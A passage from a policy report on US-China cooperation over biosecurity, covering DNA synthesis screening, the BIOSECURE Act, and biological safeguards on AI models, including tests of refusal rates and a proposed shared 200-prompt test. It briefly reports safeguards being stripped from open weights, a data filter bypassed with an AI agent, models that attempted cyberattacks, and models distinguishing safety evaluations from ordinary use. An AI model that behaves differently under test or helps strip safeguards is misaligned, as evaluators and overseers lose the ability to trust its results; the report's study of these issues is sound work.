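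Suppliers could detect split orders more reliably if they compared records. Companies in one country might do this through a national clearing house, but it would miss a buyer who split an order between an American and a Chinese supplier. To catch such buyers, the two countries would have to share customers' details or use encryption to look for related orders without revealing other orders. This moves towards contingent cooperation, because each country would be giving the other sensitive commercial information. Mehta and Hopkins observe that mistrust already discourages the two countries from sharing information about suspicious customers. They cite an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas, whose discovery led to calls for tighter controls on Chinese suppliers.

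Benchtop synthesizers create a different kind of gap because they make DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no supplier handles the order. The American policy requires new machines to block any job that verified screening software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall notes that the policy does not cover the many machines already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to.

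ChinaTalk considers benchtop DNA synthesizers a limited threat for now, because commercial suppliers can make longer DNA more cheaply. That gives governments some time to agree on rules for new machines before many more are in use. A common rule would benefit both countries, since either could import a machine the other had failed to secure. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November that, as far as they could tell, nobody in the world was working full-time on securing these machines.

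Enforcement may be a weakness in both countries. In the United States, NIST's duties depend on available funds, and a later president could change the whole policy because it is not set in law. China's controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl show that a ministry can restrict a product without checking every seller. Enforcing a Chinese screening rule would require inspectors who understand the software and are willing to penalise local companies that bring in jobs and taxes. Beijing could issue such a rule quickly and still take years to enforce it.

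### Rivalry over biotechnology

The United States and China compete in the industry they would be regulating. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the US and its partners lead in the more profitable areas of biological manufacturing, such as medicines, while China specialises in bulk industrial products and is narrowing the gap. Officials on either side might therefore suspect that a safety rule was meant to slow their companies down.

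That suspicion is probably misplaced for screening itself. ChinaTalk points out that ordering DNA takes days, whereas developing a drug takes years, so a short check would hardly affect the outcome. Large suppliers might even benefit, because the rule would stop cheaper competitors from skipping the checks. Smaller companies would find the cost harder to bear, but free software and shared customer checks could reduce it.

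American restrictions on Chinese biotechnology companies are a more serious obstacle. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, stops federal agencies from buying equipment or services from designated "biotechnology companies of concern", and stops recipients of federal money from using that equipment or those services in funded work (K&L Gates, *BIOSECURE Act*, 2026). The final law names no companies, though an earlier version of the bill named BGI. The White House budget office has until December 2026 to publish the first list (Mondaq, *BIOSECURE And The Shift To Secure Biotech Supply Chains*). The restrictions will start only after further rules in 2027 and 2028, and some existing contracts may continue for up to five years after that.

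The BIOSECURE Act could weaken the effect of the screening policy abroad. Mehta and Hopkins expect foreign suppliers to adopt American standards to keep their American customers, and IFP knows of a German company that improved its screening for this reason. A Chinese company that the Act shuts out of federally funded research would not have this incentive, so the United States would give up one of its few ways to influence that company's screening. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would restore some of the incentive, because it would also cover sales to private customers.

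In October 2026 the Treasury Department proposed further limits, this time on American investment. The National Law Review reports that the rule would require Americans to notify the government of some biotechnology deals involving countries of concern and would prohibit others. The underlying law counts China among those countries. Prohibited deals would include those involving work on many medicines, biofuels, gene-sequencing technology and automated laboratories, as well as certain dangerous agents and toxins. The public had until 7 December to comment, so the final version may be narrower.

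The Treasury rule concerns investment, so it would not directly stop the two countries from agreeing on DNA checks or using the same free software. But Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should open their biotechnology industry to outside tests when the department making the request is trying to keep American money out of that industry. A separate July policy prohibits certain federally funded life-science projects with countries of concern, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. American scientists who wanted to develop screening methods with Chinese colleagues might therefore need private funding.

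Some American arguments for screening could add to Chinese suspicion. Mehta and Hopkins note that nearly all independent screening services are American, and they recommend tax incentives and export finance to help these services sell abroad. They also present stricter rules as a way to give American companies an early lead. That argument may win votes in Congress, but in Beijing it could make screening look like a plan to create customers for American software.

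The United States could reduce this problem by accepting any screening program that passes a public test, including a Chinese one. It could also decide whether a supplier screens properly separately from whether American agencies may buy from it. BGI might then be recognized for screening properly even if agencies were barred from buying from it because of concerns about genetic data or military links. American laboratories might still be unable to use its DNA, but they would be safer if BGI refused to sell to people likely to misuse it.

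## Biological safeguards on AI models

An AI developer can act while someone is still planning a dangerous project, whereas a DNA supplier can stop it only when that person places an order. How much the developer can do depends on whether the model runs only on company servers or is open-weight.

### How the safeguards work

Developers can safeguard a model in four ways. Before training, they can remove hazardous biology from its training data. They can then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Once the model is in service, they can run classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block some of them. They can also limit access, such as by letting only verified researchers use the most capable version.

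| Safeguard | Where it operates | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out hazardous data | In training | Remains until someone trains the model on the missing material |
| Training the model to refuse | In the model's parameters | Remains at first, but users can remove it |
| Filtering requests and answers | On the developer's servers | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds a filter |
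| Limiting access | In the developer's customer accounts | Gone |

Filtering hazardous biological data out of pretraining is the most durable safeguard because a user has to teach the model something new to undo it, whereas refusal training only suppresses knowledge the model still has. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem and reports that undoing strict data filtering takes orders of magnitude more compute than undoing safeguards added after training.

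*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known test on chatbots, trained language models on text with dual-use biology removed, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the filtering did not reduce their general abilities. But they could still use hazardous information included in their input. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, as quoted by China Daily, raises a related concern about systems with tools for looking up documents.

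Filtering is a harder choice for biological design tools, because the hazardous data may be what makes the tool useful. The 2026 protein study removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models, especially the larger ones, became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but no worse at those involving other proteins. Vaccine designers would lose the same abilities as attackers. Filtering may also protect less than it seems to. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) reports that a researcher with an AI agent got around data filtering in one biological model cheaply and within a weekend.

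### Tests of Chinese and American models

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the test, though less often than the other Chinese models. It was also capable enough to be a concern, scoring 74.5% on a set of expert-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79.0% to 83.0% for three leading American models.

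CAISI keeps its biology questions private. It graded answers on whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not on whether they were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look dangerous. CAISI also tested the American models with their public filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any. This comparison fairly reflects what an attacker could get from each model, but it doesn't show how often Z.ai's own service refuses. Filters also affected the results of Agarwal (2026), *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, a small audit of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Agarwal tested the model through Moonshot's service, with its filter on, and through another host without one, and found that some refusals came from the filter rather than the model.

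The widest comparison of refusals comes from SecureBio, the American biosecurity group that reanalysed the uplift trial. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts by 15 experts with doctorates, which SecureBio put to 52 models from ten developers. The announcement names no funder. The prompts fall into three groups:

- 249 that a model should refuse for everyone
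- 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers
- 144 harmless ones that it should always answer

Models refused anywhere from under 10% to almost 100% of the questions in the first two groups combined. The best open-weight model refused less than half. Many of the models that seldom refused were old or small, so a low refusal rate does not always mean much danger. Nearly every model answered almost all the harmless questions, and none answered fewer than 75%. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that refusals disrupt legitimate research, but SecureBio found that most of the wrongly refused questions were closely related to dangerous subjects.

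SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability. CAISI's results suggest a slightly longer gap, since GLM-5.2 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. On either estimate, an attacker refused by the best closed model may only have to wait a few months for an equally capable open model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also tested American models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models score up to 60% above a baseline set by PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions. They are up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, although the uplift trial in Massachusetts found no clear benefit for novices. The report also finds that safeguards have improved but still have weaknesses.

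The institute had never published a separate assessment of a Chinese model until it tested Kimi K3 with CAISI in July 2026, according to Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*. CAISI's published findings focus on hacking and show that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. That result is a reason to worry about the model's biological safeguards, but it does not measure them. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than hacking ability, which may help explain why governments have published less about it.

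An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, did receive a biological evaluation. MacCarthy and Schonander report that it rejected requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. They do not say who paid for the evaluation, and they give no figures, so their account supports the general pattern but does not show how large the difference was.

### What Chinese evaluators and developers report

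Americans have found weaker refusals in Chinese models, and Chinese organisations have found serious gaps too. If the findings had come only from Americans, Beijing could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. NIST, for example, published a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates".

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested Chinese and American models in July 2025. It sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones. Risks in the yellow zone require stronger safeguards and controlled release, and those in the red zone require a halt. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk. Many combined extensive dual-use knowledge with inadequate safeguards. The February 2026 update to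 the report, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, covers newer models and has new results for five other risks, but none for biology.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, tracks 15 developers around the world. According to its *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the highest biological risk score it recorded rose 38% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, while scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low and stable. As a Chinese group, Concordia AI had no obvious reason to favour those two companies. Headlines in its *AI Safety in China* reported better safeguards against misuse in May 2026 and a severalfold rise in risk scores that August. Concordia AI had launched a new version of its platform in July, so part of that rise could come from a change of method.

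Chinese developers have themselves said little about biology. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's coding ability but, CAISI notes, reported no results for safeguards. A former State Department official claims in Just Security that Chinese developers neither test rigorously nor publish extensive documentation, which is probably too sweeping for late 2026. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September, and in October a new safety department at ByteDance and new limits by Moonshot on help with hacking. Concordia AI's headlines on these changes do not mention biological safeguards.

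### How far the standards bind anyone

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework and has updated it every September since 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, experts from Alibaba, Huawei and other institutions contributed to version 2.0, which warned about biological weapons, so those companies at least know what it recommends. Version 3.0, from September 2026, warns of models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments, and says developers should check safety during training.

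The framework is guidance, and China's binding rules are mainly in its measures on generative AI services, technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and register the service before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. But publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service, so these legal duties could fail to apply to the type of release that most concerns biosecurity specialists.

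Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that China's internet regulator keeps its influence through yearly updates to the framework. Guidance can matter a good deal in China because companies may expect it to become binding. But official attention to biology has been uneven. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* observes that a government white paper on arms control discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but no other use of AI for weapons of mass destruction. In September 2026, Concordia reported that the internet regulator had flagged risks from the combination of AI and biology.

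Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory also wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025, which the laboratory applies in its tests. The framework's red and yellow lines resemble the thresholds that American companies use. Neither organisation can compel a developer to stop at a red line.

Safeguards in the United States also depend mostly on what companies choose to do. At least 12 AI companies had published frameworks for the most serious risks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these frameworks typically cover when the company will test its models and when it would halt development. Each company writes its own framework, can rewrite it later, and judges whether its models have crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.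 A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them set the thresholds.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require tests for catastrophic risks, outside evaluators and regular disclosure. Chinese regulators currently have legal power over public chatbots but have mostly used it to control content, while American companies have detailed biological thresholds that they largely enforce on themselves. An agreement that each government will "apply its existing rules" would leave both weaknesses in place.

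### What the two countries could exchange

Testing methods are the easiest thing to share. Liu and colleagues describe two kinds of biological test. One measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, and the other measures whether it has hazardous knowledge and refuses to give it. Western evaluators test much the same things, so officials could compare how they grade a partly helpful answer, or how many attempts they allow, without revealing any test questions. These comparisons would make Treasury Secretary Bessent's promise to exchange "best practices" more specific.

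Each side would learn more from scores, which would be most useful before a release. Once Z.ai has published a model, CAISI can download it and run its own tests, but Chinese evaluators can only send questions to Claude or GPT through the public service. The United States would therefore gain mainly by getting results on Chinese models earlier, and China by getting results on closed models that its evaluators can never fully examine.

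Warnings about a released model are harder to act on, because nobody can recall the copies. The receiving government could still ask hosting sites to restrict the model, and it could tell DNA suppliers what to look for, since they remain a later barrier to misuse. The developer could also fix the next version. According to Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in 2025, but the results then stalled inside the US government. With a private channel to the developer's regulator, the US could have put them to some use. If a release were staged, a warning could arrive before the weights were public, when it would be much more useful.

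The exchange could also cover biological design tools and their training data. According to Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. Developers can restrict these tools by licensing them, vetting users or filtering data, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that many are openly available. A shared list of data to exclude would help only if both countries followed it, since a developer in one could train on data still available in the other's databases. It would also need exceptions for vaccine and disease surveillance work, with controlled access to the complete data.

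Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* argues that the United States should monitor online forums for groups building harmful tools from open models, and should not rule out sharing such intelligence with China. Intelligence agencies would worry about exposing their methods, but a warning that named only the tool and the danger would reveal less than one that explained how they had found the tool.

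### An agreed test of 200 prompts

Suppose the two governments agree on 200 dangerous prompts. Each tests them on a leading domestic model and reports that the model refused 190, or 95%. If the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 91% to 97%, using a method suited to proportions near 100%.

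Despite the identical scores, one model might be answering dangerous requests twice as often as the other, because the margin of error on the difference between the scores is about 4.3 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take 800 prompts. Attackers also don't ask random questions, a problem that more prompts would not solve. If the ten answered prompts all concerned the same virus, the model might answer every prompt about that virus and still score 95%.

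Attackers can also retry after a refusal. If a model refused each attempt with 95% probability, independently of the others, the chance of at least one answer in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real refusals are not independent, since a model may always refuse one question and always answer another, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Sampling error is the smaller part of the uncertainty, because the other government would be relying on a report. It could not confirm:

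- that the model in the test was the one the public would get
- whether the refusals came from the model or from a filter that users of the weights can leave out
- that the developer had not trained the model on those 200 prompts
- that both sides counted a vague or partial answer in the same way
- that this was the only run, and not the best of several

A model may also behave differently under test. According to Fattahi's summary, models have learned to distinguish safety evaluations from ordinary use. Test scores also go out of date. SecureBio found that, over three months, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter, while refusals by two other American models fell.

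Some of these gaps have practical remedies. Each side could report the result with and without filters. It could also attach a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer published the weights, anyone could check whether the fingerprint matched. Outsiders couldn't check the fingerprint of a closed model because they never see the file.

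A neutral body could hold back half the prompts until the day of the test to catch a developer that had trained on it. If a model refused 99 of the 100 known prompts but only 80 of the 100 new ones, the gap would show that its developer had trained on the known ones. The governments would still have to trust each other about who ran the test and whether they reported every result. This level of assurance may be enough for demonstrated cooperation, because each side would want to know its own model's weaknesses anyway, but it would be a poor reason to give up a safeguard or a technological lead in return.

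### Hazardous questions and revealing scores

Attackers and rival governments could both learn from a good set of dangerous questions, and SecureBio gives its prompts only to developers and verified researchers who apply. The two governments could agree on a list of topics and each write their own questions. Each side could then keep its questions private, but the scores would be less comparable because one side might write easier questions.

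Tests of refusal are safer to share than tests of ability because an evaluator can recognise a refusal without knowing the correct answer, so no answer key needs to exist. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for evaluations as a research priority. Such infrastructure could eventually let one side test a model without seeing its parameters or revealing the questions. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without handing it over. However, nobody has shown that two rival governments would trust such a system with biological tests.

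Test results can also reveal capability. A rival can infer from a high score on a difficult laboratory problem what the model could do for a military programme, and an attacker can learn from a list of failed refusals which model to use. The governments could exchange refusal rates by broad topic and report ability only as a simple statement, such as whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. They would still need to report ability because a 50% refusal rate matters much more if the model can help with virology.

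This objection is weak for open-weight models, since a rival can already measure everything the exchange would disclose. It is stronger for American companies, whose best models may exist for months before the public sees them. Another risk is that governments could use the results politically. Chinese officials who remember Lutnick's statement may expect Washington to use an honest report of a weakness to advertise American products. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its results on Chinese models. Exchanging such results privately would make them less useful in public argument, but also harder for outside researchers to check.

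### Open weights and the two industries

Any rule on open-weight models would mainly affect China. Chan writes in *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI* that Chinese companies overwhelmingly dominate open models. Of the models Liu and colleagues chose for their 2026 tests, six of the eight Chinese ones were open, compared with one of the five American ones. Publishing weights has brought Chinese companies users around the world and earned Beijing goodwill.

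According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 to "encourage open-source" but also warned about the pace of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider their open distribution an unacceptable risk. Concordia wrote that China's new AI export controls in October were "not the end of open weight". If the United States proposed a ban on open-weight releases, it would be asking Beijing to abandon a policy it recently reaffirmed.

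*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests a less drastic rule: developers would release a model in stages and open it fully only when credible evidence shows that they can control the risks. The rule would apply to both American and Chinese developers, and most models could stay open. But it would still burden Chinese developers more, since they release more models openly. The United States could balance this by accepting duties that fall mainly on closed models, such as letting outside evaluators test a model before the company uses it internally, or protecting its weights against theft.

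Data filtering would burden Chinese companies less than a ban. A developer could keep publishing its models and leave out only a narrow part of biology that few customers need. If filtering preserves general abilities, as *Deep Ignorance* reports, the developer would lose little in the market. But the developer has to decide to filter before training begins, so filtering cannot fix Kimi K3 or any other model already released. Researchers also still need to show that filtering works in models as large as the best Chinese ones.

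Chinese developers could make this change without an American concession, and American companies that publish weights, such as Google with its Gemma models, could do the same. The remaining reason to hold back would be fear that a rival's unfiltered model might be slightly better at biology. Exchanging test results could reduce that fear if both sides published their weights, because each could check the other's results.
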